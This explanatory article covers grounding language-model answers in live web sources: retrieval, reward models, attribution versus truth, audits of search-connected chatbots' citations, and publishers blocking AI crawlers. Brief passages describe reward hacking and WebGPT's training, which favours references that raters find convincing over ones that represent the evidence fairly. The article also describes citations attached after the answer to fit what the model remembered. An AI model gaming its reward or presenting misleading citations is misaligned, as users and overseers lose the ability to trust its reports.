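# Grounding language-model answers in live network sources, and what full grounding would take

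## What grounding in live network sources means, and what full grounding would require

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, and after training it can answer questions about the world without looking anything up. Developers now commonly connect models to a search engine, so that a model can read current web pages before it answers and list the pages its statements are based on. This practice is called grounding. Live network sources are the pages, databases and services that a model reads over a network while it is in use, as opposed to the text it was trained on.

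Most grounding today is partial. The model searches for some questions and answers others from memory, and a citation beside a paragraph may support only part of it. Full grounding would mean testing every factual statement against live sources, both during training and when the model answers. One argument for it is that a model cannot learn to admit ignorance, state its confidence accurately or avoid deceiving people unless something outside the model establishes which of its statements are true. The strength of that argument depends largely on what full grounding would require.

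### Weights, retrieval and reward

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how a language model comes to have answers. The model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), encodes each token as a list of numbers, and estimates a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program compares this estimate with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that the correct token becomes more probable in that context. After training on hundreds of billions of words, the model gives "Paris" a very high probability after "The capital of France is". The weights contain no list of facts with sources, and they cannot reflect events after the date the training text ends, known as the knowledge cutoff.

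Retrieval changes a model's input but not its weights. A program runs a search and places passages from the results in the model's context window, the text the model processes when making each prediction. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. A passage reporting that Spain beat England makes the model more likely to answer "Spain" when asked who won. The model may still not follow the passage, because each prediction depends on both the weights and the context window, and either can determine the answer when they conflict.

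Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The model produces a complete answer, some procedure gives it a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early case in which OpenAI taught its GPT-3 model to answer questions using a text-only web browser. OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person read two answers with their references and marked which was better. Such judgements are labels, meaning assessments of a model's output that can be used to train it.

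People cannot label every answer that comes up during reinforcement learning, so the team trained a second model, a reward model, to predict what they would have preferred. It reads a question and an answer with references and returns a score r, scaled so that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If answer A scores one point higher, there is about a 73% chance that a rater would prefer it. Reinforcement learning then trained the browsing model to score higher, with a penalty for drifting far from the behaviour in the demonstrations. The penalty guards against answers that the reward model scores highly but a person would not like. Producing such answers is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to measure.

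### One grounded answer, step by step

Google's documentation for its Gemini models uses the question of who won the Euro 2024 football tournament as an example. The model first decides whether to search, then writes the query "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the equivalent documentation for the Claude models, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and facts about organisations that may have changed, but answers directly when asked about established facts, mathematics or basic science. One query is often too few. Anthropic gives one to three searches as typical for a single fact and ten or more for research that compares several things.

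The search engine returns a list of results. When the model needs a whole page, it can call a separate fetching tool. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, for example, retrieves the full text of a given address and extracts the text of PDF files, but cannot read sites that build their pages in the browser with JavaScript. The model then has to select the relevant text, because a long page may hold only one relevant sentence. In WebGPT, the model did this with a command that quoted an extract from the page it was viewing. The system saved the extract with the page's title and domain, and the model later wrote its answer from the question and the saved extracts. Recent Claude models can instead write and run code that filters the search results before they reach the context window.

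Gemini then writes a two-sentence answer: Spain won by beating England 2–1 in the final, and this was Spain's record fourth European title. The system attaches a page from Al Jazeera to the first sentence and one from UEFA to the second. The two sentences contain at least five claims, meaning statements that someone could check separately as true or false (the winner, the opponent, the score, the number of titles, and the record). A page can easily support four of them without mentioning the fifth.

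The sequence that Google documents ends with the citations. A further step is to have a checker, usually a second language model with search, decide for each claim whether the sources support or contradict it. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) ran such a check from outside on ChatGPT, Perplexity and Qwen Chat. They broke each response into small units, compared every unit with the evidence cited for it, and separately rated the credibility of the cited sites. They needed both measurements because an answer can match its source exactly even when the source is a disinformation site.

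### Support, truth and faithfulness

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) gives the most careful definition of support. A statement s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to P, s", with s interpreted relative to a stated time. The definition deliberately does not require P to be accurate, so an inaccurate page can fully ground a false claim.

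*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) shows how far an answer's support from a source can differ from its truth. The paper describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs each answer with a verbatim quotation from a page found through Google Search. Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, and the team used their judgements to train the reward model. The team then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

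The same base model without search was truthful more often, in 31.0% of answers against 22.4%, but it also gave uninformative replies more often. WebGPT did better on the same benchmark, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. It also beat GPT-3 without a browser. Nakano and colleagues attributed this to a preference for reliable sources, which came partly from Bing's filtering and partly from the instructions to raters. Both systems are years old, and the two teams' set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison. Still, requiring a model to cite sources evidently does not determine how truthful it will be. Much depends on which pages the search returns and what the raters accept as support.

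Developers nevertheless tend to measure support because, as Nakano and colleagues explain, it is easier to judge than truth. Judging whether an arbitrary claim is true can take expertise and hours of research, and raters disagree. To judge whether a given passage supports a claim, raters can follow a written procedure. Support is therefore a stand-in for truth, and it is only as reliable as the sources.

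Faithfulness to a supplied document is narrower still. Someone who asks a model to summarize a contract wants the summary to stick to the contract, regardless of what is on the web. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability separately from answering with a search tool and from answering from the model's weights alone. A model can do well on one of these tests and poorly on another. Among the fifteen models in the December 2025 results, which newer models have since overtaken, OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth with search and fourteenth at staying within a document.

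Philosophers use "grounding" in a different sense. The symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990, is the question of how the symbols inside a machine could have meaning that doesn't depend on a human interpreter.

### Full network grounding and its conditions

"Full network grounding" has no settled definition in the literature. As a working definition, a model has full network grounding when a checker tests every checkable claim it makes against live sources, both in training and in use. A claim is grounded only if an identified source supports it and the model made the claim because of that source. Greetings, fiction and matters of taste are excluded because they make no checkable claims.

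Training belongs in the definition because developers want to use it to shape three behaviours. Abstention is declining to answer, or marking a claim as unknown, because the model is likely to be wrong. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of claims made with that confidence that prove true. Deception is causing a false belief, either by stating something the model does not take to be true or by selecting true statements misleadingly.

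Taken literally, the definition sets seven conditions, and any of them can fail while the rest hold.

Relevant sources have to exist, and the model has to be able to reach them. Suppose the board of a small company voted yesterday to close an office and has announced nothing. The claim that the office will close is true, but no page supports it, so a checker's search would turn up nothing, just as it would for an invented claim. Support can also be missing for claims that aren't secret. Menick and colleagues point out that their model could hardly have found a page stating that Red Bull does not make wings grow, since hardly anyone would write one. They also give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which would take a list of every president's occupations to support. Their third example is a statistical claim, that less than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants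 contain the word "foam". A checker that treats missing support as falsehood will penalise true statements like these, while one that returns "unknown" will provide no label for training.

The sources must also be current when the model answers, and the model must consult them. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, examines ChatGPT's answers about the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro by US forces in January 2026. Hours after the raid, reporters from *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it, and it replied, "That didn't happen." On 5 January, two days after the attack, the Tow Center asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model between the two tests, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when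 to search. Two tests of one question cannot establish a failure rate, but they show that a model with live access can still answer with complete assurance from weights that predate the event.

Reliability is harder to ensure than currency, because agreement between pages may not be evidence that they are right. If a reference site gives the wrong birth year for a minor composer and forty other pages copy it, a checker that looks for corroboration will find forty-one sources that agree and none that disagree. If each page had a 10% chance of being wrong and the pages were independent, two of them would agree on the same wrong year at most 1% of the time. When the second page copies the first, the chance stays at 10%, however many more pages copy it. The checker would need to know where each page got its information, but this is seldom stated. A list of approved sites would not solve the problem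 either. Menick and colleagues rejected one because even Wikipedia contains errors and no curated list would cover every claim of interest.

The source also has to support the exact claim. A page that correctly gives the adult dose of a medicine can lead to a wrong answer when the question is about a child's dose. *MisleadQA* (2026) is a dataset that pairs a true statement whose scope does not fit the question with a false statement whose scope does, both supporting the same wrong option. Models picked the wrong option after reading the out-of-scope statement even when, asked separately, they classified it as out of scope. Adding the correct evidence nearly removed that effect, but the effect of the false statement persisted. The dataset's statements are single sentences that spell out their scope. Long web pages often leave the scope implicit, so the problem may well be worse there.

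A checker faces a related difficulty before opening a page, because claims depend on their context. Rashkin and colleagues use the sentence "He was 25 years old", from a conversation about the Beatles guitarist George Harrison. To check it, someone must first expand it to say that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. If the expansion is wrong, the checker tests a claim the model never made.

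Dependence on the source is the condition that readers are least able to verify. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Their example is the question of Germany's capital. A model that already has "Berlin" in its weights can write the answer first and then attach any retrieved page that contains the word. The citation is wrong if that page is about Berlin's nightlife, but if the page states that Berlin is the capital, the output is identical to that of a model that relied on it.

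Khan and Bhuyan (2026) demonstrated this fault in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Their model, working from five passages, correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into another of the passages, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked the question again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there. On two of their three Wikipedia-based question sets, the same thing happened for roughly one claim in seven. The experiment shows that the citation followed matching words, but not whether the name came from the article or from the model's weights. Testing that would require altering the fact in the article and checking whether the answer changed with it. The distinction matters when the weights and the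 page disagree, because a model that fits citations to remembered answers will keep giving the old answer after the facts have changed.

Coverage, the requirement that the check reach every claim, is very demanding. If each of n claims is independently supported with probability p, the whole answer is supported with probability pⁿ. For an answer of 30 claims, that is about 0.55 when p is 0.98 and about 0.21 when p is 0.95. To reach 0.95 for the whole answer, p would have to be about 0.998.

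Errors are seldom independent, because one bad page can spoil several claims at once. If 98% of claims are supported, an answer of 30 claims contains 0.6 unsupported claims on average. The share of answers with no unsupported claims could then be anywhere from 40%, if no answer has more than one, to 98%, if the errors fill a few answers completely. The per-claim rate, which evaluations usually report, therefore leaves the reliability of whole answers quite uncertain.

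Scoring each claim in an answer would not catch what the answer leaves out. Menick and colleagues mention the case of citing a study that several later studies failed to replicate. It is true, and sourced, that the study found an effect, but a reader who isn't told about the failed replications will come away with a false belief. Faithfulness checks tend to exclude omissions on purpose. The check in *MAM-AI* (2026), a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts contradictions of the source and unsupported additions as failures, but not omissions, because an incomplete answer invents nothing. This is sensible when the concern is an invented dose, but it would be a poor way to detect deception.

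Models also don't readily notice the gap. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews that mislead by omitting background from the full article, and it found that open models often failed to compare the preview with the article at all. One workable remedy is to list in advance what a good answer must contain. Cheng and colleagues had human annotators write down the essential facts for each of about 1,500 questions about images, but nobody can do that for every question users might ask.

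The last condition is that the same check can run during training at an acceptable cost. WebGPT resembles an early instance of full network grounding because it had live web access in both training and use, but its reward came from a reward model's prediction of which answer a person would prefer. No checker tested individual claims against the web during training. Nakano and colleagues noted that this procedure encourages the model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly. Other projects have since used search as part of the reward calculation.

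Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches. At one to three searches per claim, checking an answer of 30 claims takes 30 to 90 searches and costs $0.30 to $0.90, not counting the cost of the text the checker has to read. That is cheap for one answer to an important question, but scoring a million such answers in a training run would cost $300,000 to $900,000 in searches alone, and 40% more at Google's listed price of $14 per 1,000. A developer would pay less if it had its own search index or if it stored results and reused them when a claim recurred, although stored results are no longer live.

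The checker's errors are a harder problem than its cost. Like the model's errors, they accumulate over the 30 claims in an answer. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of well-supported claims, independently of one another, it will find at least one fault in about 45% of answers that have none. A reward reserved for flawless answers would therefore be withheld from nearly half of the answers that deserved it.

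## How well today's search-connected models support what they say

Researchers, broadcasters and fact-checking organisations have tested some of these conditions on widely used assistants. Their headline figures range from about 5% of answers with a clear error to 45% with a significant fault, partly because the tests measure different things. If a voter asks for the deadline to request a postal ballot, the assistant may give an old date from its weights without searching. It may search but open a page about another state, or cite the right state's page for a date that the page does not contain. It may also give the correct date from its weights and then attach a page that happens to confirm it.

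Each of these four failures needs its own test, because marking answers right or wrong does not separate them, and in the fourth the answer is right anyway. For the first, the tester has to find out whether a search ran. For the second, the tester has to know which page holds the answer. The third requires comparing each claim with the page cited for it, and the fourth requires changing the page to see whether the answer changes too. Newer versions have replaced many of the models in the studies below, so each rate holds only for the models and dates given.

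### Questions that should have triggered a search

Searching takes computing power and delays the answer, so assistants do not search every time. A routing system estimates from the prompt and its context whether the model can answer from its weights alone. According to CJR, the companies do not disclose how their routing works, and it probably changes constantly. ChatGPT's contradictory answers about the capture of Maduro probably came from a routing error. Perplexity also gave *Wired* a wrong answer about the raid, and its spokesman said the system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so used less computing power on it. The reply suggested that any "sensational claims" the user had seen probably came from misinformation, although the user was right.

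A developer can measure this failure by marking which logged questions needed fresh information and counting those that triggered no search. Outsiders usually see only the answer and its links, but they can ask the same question on many days. If the answer is sometimes right and sometimes wrong while the model stays the same, the cause is probably the search step or the randomness in how the model picks words.

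For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established falsehoods. But several of them dated England's last major football trophy correctly to 2025 on some days and wrongly to 2022 on others. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, a rate the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025.

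Either a missing search or a search that returned an old page could explain all of these errors. The examples were also picked because they were wrong, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, an informal five-question test from autumn 2026, has the same limits. In that test, Claude had search enabled but named the iPhone 17 as Apple's newest phone after Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro.

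### Searches that find the wrong page

The most detailed figures on retrieval come from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Stanford University and the cloud company Together AI. On each of fourteen days in February 2026, the team tested six models with search on against that day's reporting from the BBC's English (US and Canada), Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day from each service, 2,100 in all. Each question asked for a specific detail, such as a figure or a place, and offered five options, with the wrong ones written to be close to the right one. The events were more recent than any of the models' training data.

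In a further test, the team changed one fact in some of the English questions to create a false premise, and added a sixth option, that there was not enough information to answer.

| Model | Correct, ordinary questions | Answers with a citation | Correct, false-premise questions | False premise noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% | 70% | 59% |
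| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% | about 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% | not tested | not tested |

The models score high on ordinary questions, partly because the test gives them answer options. When the team repeated the test for one day in April without the options, accuracy across the models fell from 86.9% to about 71%, though their ranking stayed the same.

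Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight types by majority vote. The largest type, at 38.8%, was retrieval failure, which includes both searches that found too little relevant information and cases where the model didn't search at all. Another 32.7% were cases of source divergence, where the model found a page on the right topic that gave different details. In one case, a Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, while English-language maritime pages put them at 10–12%, and the tested models answered from the English pages. Only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading the correct page. Retrieval failure and source divergence together accounted for errors in 8.5% of all 12,600 answers, and misreading for errors in 0.4%.

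These labels are less certain than the decimals suggest. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. More importantly, an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the BBC article, even if it was defensible. For example, one article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, so a model that gave the usual figure of 4,096 km (about 2,545 miles) was marked wrong. Some of the 32.7% therefore reflects questions with more than one reasonable answer. An automated checker would also find two on-topic pages with different numbers and have to work out which one the claim was about.

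Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, against 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The models wrote fluent Hindi, so Suzgun and colleagues attribute the errors to the search step. The citations fit that explanation, since for Hindi questions the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The study's design probably widened the gap, because the team sent all its queries from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages, and because BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories, which the models handled badly in every language. But Hindi still came last when the team compared only education stories.

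The questions with false premises show how a user's mistake can spoil a search. One article reported a finding by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question attributed the figure to the Heritage Foundation. A model that searches for the topic finds the number and picks "53%" without correcting the attribution. GPT-5 scored 19% on such questions, compared with 17% for guessing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false premises but scored only 46%, because it often flagged the problem and then chose a wrong option. Readers would still have seen the warning, so the score probably understates how useful those answers were. The test covered 100 English questions per model, all altered by the same procedure, and doesn't show how often ordinary users would run into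 this problem.

If retrieval is the main weakness, giving models better pages should make their answers more accurate. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". It measured how closely fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, all released by spring 2025, matched those ratings, using a score from 0 to 1 called macro F1. For each rating, the score combines how often the model was right when it gave that rating with how many of the claims PolitiFact rated that way the model identified. It then averages the six results equally.

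Answering from memory, the standard models scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. The team also built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the six that best matched the claim. These summaries raised the score of GPT-4o with search by another 0.16 and that of GPT-4o mini with search by another 0.24. Across all models, the summaries improved scores by 233% on average.

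That last figure needs a large caveat, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six for 98% of claims, so the models usually only had to recognise the answer in front of them. The result shows that they can match a claim to a relevant text and use its conclusion, but we can infer little from it about how well they would weigh raw evidence. It does give a rough idea of how much worse models do when they have to search for the answer themselves. The same verdicts were freely available on the web, yet GPT-4o with search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in only 46% of its answers.

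Google's models performed worse with search switched on. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a web address in 14 of roughly 6,100 answers, and its reasoning version gave none. DeVerna and colleagues take this as a failure to retrieve useful pages, but the models could also have not searched, or searched and left out the links.

### Citations that do not support the claim

To measure citation support separately, Vykopal and colleagues forced search on in the web versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Qwen Chat in the second half of 2025. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They phrased each claim in six ways, three from a user who wanted to verify it and three from one who already believed it, which made 600 conversations per model.

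An open model, Llama 3.3 70B, then checked each factual statement, first rewriting it to make sense on its own. The system split the cited pages into 500-character pieces and selected the five most similar to each statement. The model used these pieces to judge whether the pages supported the statement, contradicted it or left it unverifiable.

| Assistant | Claims a cited page supports | Claims a credible cited page supports | Rated sources that are credible | Sources per conversation |
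|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.0% | 81.1% | 86.3% | 6 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 84.5% | 75.5% | 71.4% | 20 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 82.8% | 77.3% | 75.2% | 14 |
| Qwen Chat | 74.1% | 71.6% | 80.0% | 8 |

Even for Perplexity, about one claim in seven had no support in the pages it cited. The method could overcount or undercount supported claims. If a statement had no citation of its own, the checker compared it with every source in the conversation, so GPT-5, with twenty sources, had more chances of a match than Perplexity, with six. The checker could also count a supported claim as unsupported if the five short pieces missed the relevant passage.

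For every assistant except GPT-5, claims about local matters were the least likely to be supported. Only 69.6% of Qwen Chat's statements on local matters had support. GPT-5's claims about the war in Ukraine were supported slightly less often than its local ones. In the 58 conversations where GPT-5 switched to its slower "thinking" mode, 85.8% of its rated sources were credible, against 69.8% in the others. GPT-5 switched modes on its own, so the difference may come from the questions.

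Citation support can get worse while accuracy improves. The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, for the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches and found that 85% of the answers were correct with Gemini 2 and 91% after Google switched to Gemini 3. The Decoder also reports that the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported by their links fell from about 54% to 40%.

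Google objected that the study had "serious holes". Search Engine Land notes that the questions came from SimpleQA, a widely used public test of short factual questions. A model may have learned the answers to such questions in training, and would then depend less on the pages it links to. Results might differ for questions about this week's news.

Few readers would notice the decline. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, only 4% of respondents said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines.

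The largest audit by human reviewers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated the answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They reviewed more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a companion guide by the BBC and EBU. The EBU reports that 45% of the answers had a significant problem. Attributions were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. A Polish repetition of the test, which its organisers presented in January 2026, gave similar results, according to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026).

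The broadcasters' 31% and the roughly 15% of unsupported claims that Vykopal and colleagues found for most assistants are in different units. The journalists counted answers with at least one serious sourcing problem, while the automated check counted individual claims. If 15% of claims lacked support and the failures were independent, 39% of answers with only three claims would contain at least one unsupported claim, so the two results could describe much the same behaviour.

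The definition of an error can matter as much as the unit. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) covers two audits from the weeks before the US elections of 3 November 2026. The evaluation company Forum AI tested eight models and found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions and found a clear factual error in 5.1%. Forum AI's figure is hard to interpret because AFP, the news agency that publicised it, did not report how many questions the company asked or how it scored them.

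Both organisations found errors in answers about how to vote. In the non-profit's audit, 13.9% of these answers were inaccurate or out of date. The share was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's protections may have been inactive because part of the test used its programming interface. The non-profit responded that it had compared results with and without the programming interface and found them similar. In Forum AI's test, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, but the actual deadline was a week earlier.

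### Citations added after the answer

A citation can pass a support check even if the model didn't use the cited page to produce its answer. Detecting such a citation means altering the page to see whether the answer changes, which tests for the causal effect that Wallat and colleagues require.

Suppose a page gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened. The tester makes a copy in which the only change is that the year is now 1937, and runs the question many times with each version. The page's influence is then

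D = P(answer is 1937 | page states 1937) − P(answer is 1937 | page states 1932).

D is near 1 when the answer changes with the page and near 0 when the page makes no difference, even if the model cites it. If the model answers "1937" in 70% of runs with the altered page and never with the original, D is 0.7.

Even this test can understate how much a page mattered. A model that relied on the original page might reject the altered one because 1937 conflicts with everything else in its training, which would lower D. If the page is removed and the model still answers "1932", either the page or the weights alone could have produced that answer originally, and the question of which one did may have no clear answer. In practice, a user needs to know whether the assistant would have noticed if the facts had changed, and the altered page tests that directly.

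The experiment is easy when the tester supplies the documents, as Khan and Bhuyan did. With a commercial assistant, the company's search system picks the pages, so an outside tester would have to put false information online by publishing altered pages, then wait for the assistant to find them. None of the audits described here did this, so their evidence on the fourth failure is indirect.

In 8.2% of the errors in the BBC news test, the model overrode the evidence it had retrieved with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 21.2%. Such overrides made up only about 1% of all answers across the six models, but Suzgun and colleagues could count an override only when it led to a wrong answer. A model could ignore the page and still be marked correct if its weights gave the same answer.

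The team also ran the English questions with search switched off, and the models got 51% to 61% right even though the events were new. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, since each question had five options. If a model can work out a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among the options for the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/5 on average, so scores of 51% and 61% imply that k is about 39% and 51%. For about two-fifths to half of the questions, then, a correct answer with a good citation is weak evidence that the cited page affected the answer.

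How often a model cites is little help here. The six models' ranking by citation rate was only weakly related to their ranking by accuracy, and the relation was not statistically significant, although six models are too few to rule out a real one. Oumi's results for Google are more suggestive, because the answers were right more often while their links supported them less often. That is what one would expect if more of the content came from the model's weights, but it would also happen if Google's system chose worse links.

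A page can also shape an answer without being cited. Searchable, a firm specialising in companies' visibility in AI search, studied ChatGPT's answers about British towns and cities. ChatGPT's searches returned information from 12.3 websites on average, and its replies used four, according to Press Gazette's *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*. A reader could not tell from the finished answer whether any of the other sites had influenced it.

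Test designers can reduce the problem by asking only questions that a model cannot answer from its weights. The question-writing instructions in *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a web search benchmark, rule out anything a model could infer from what was known before March 2025 and require answers that combine several articles. A correct answer to such a question is good evidence that the search contributed to it. This works for recent news, but models can answer most questions people ask assistants at least partly from their weights.

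### What search adds to memory

Search helps a great deal with recent events. On the English news questions, turning it off lowered the models' accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions. The gain from search was smallest in Hindi, as low as 15 points for GPT-5, because the searches so often missed the right article. On the political claims, most of which were older, search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but didn't help Google's. Chatbots that search also seem able to resist some planted falsehoods. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that chatbots repeated foreign propaganda less readily than search engines did.

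A model can make mistakes when it turns search results into an answer. On 4 August 2026, Gemini told Full Fact's researchers that 12,210 people had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. Full Fact found that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July, TRT Haber reports. Both figures and the subtraction were correct, but the result included the people who had arrived on 1 August. A checker that looked for a page stating 12,210 would have found no support. If no page had published a half-year total, it would probably have found none for the right number either. To tell the two apart, it would have had to redo the calculation and notice the extra day.

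## Sources that models cannot reach

Better searching would fix many of the errors these audits found and would probably close much of the gap between Hindi and the other languages. It wouldn't help when the page that settles a claim blocks AI companies' software or is open only to subscribers, or when nobody has written such a page. A checker has the same limits because it searches the same web as the model it checks.

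### How websites turn crawlers away

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Since 1994, site owners have been able to use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay out of parts of their sites, but compliance is voluntary. AI companies run separate crawlers for separate jobs. OpenAI's GPTBot collects text for training, OAI-SearchBot supplies its search engine, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page in response to a user's question. An owner can therefore disallow GPTBot and still allow ChatGPT-User.

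*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined the world's million most visited sites in August and September 2025. GPTBot was completely barred by 10.6% of them and by 25.2% of the top thousand, while 4.0% of the million barred Google's ordinary search crawler.

News publishers are much stricter, and their restrictions have grown quickly. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) tracked more than 3,000 reputable news sites using old copies of their robots.txt files from the Internet Archive. The share of these sites that barred at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% by May 2025.

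Most of these publishers also block crawlers that fetch pages for users. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* covers about 100 of the largest news sites in the United States and Britain. The last row below gives its main results, as reported by Search Engine Journal.

| Study | Sites | Sites barring training crawlers | Sites barring search or user-fetch crawlers |
|---|---|---|---|
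| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Million most visited | GPTBot: 10.6% | ChatGPT-User: 6.5% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Reputable news | GPTBot: over 50% | ChatGPT-User: 40–50% |
| BuzzStream | Largest US and UK news | At least one: 79% | At least one: 71% |

Across the web, site owners block ChatGPT-User about 40% less often than GPTBot, but the difference is much smaller among news sites. Press Gazette quotes one reason from the *Telegraph*'s head of search traffic, who said that chatbots send publishers few readers and so give them almost nothing in exchange for access. Only 24 of the 50 biggest sites in BuzzStream's study allowed ChatGPT-User.

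Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, surveyed 11,100 popular pages in 2026. It found that 12.7% of sites barred at least one AI crawler by name and another 27.2% barred all bots. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the 4.0% that barred Google's crawler in 2025, unless many of these sites make an exception for Google. The two surveys also used different samples, so they can't show whether blocking has grown since 2025. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 51 of 100 newspaper sites barred GPTBot, while 12 explicitly allowed OAI-SearchBot and 8 explicitly allowed ChatGPT-User.

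Reliable news sites tend to bar AI crawlers more often than unreliable ones. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap for GPTBot, which 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting barred, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Both teams took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so any bias in its judgements would affect both results. If the pattern is real, a checker may be unable to open the newspaper that disproved a story even when it can open the site that invented it.

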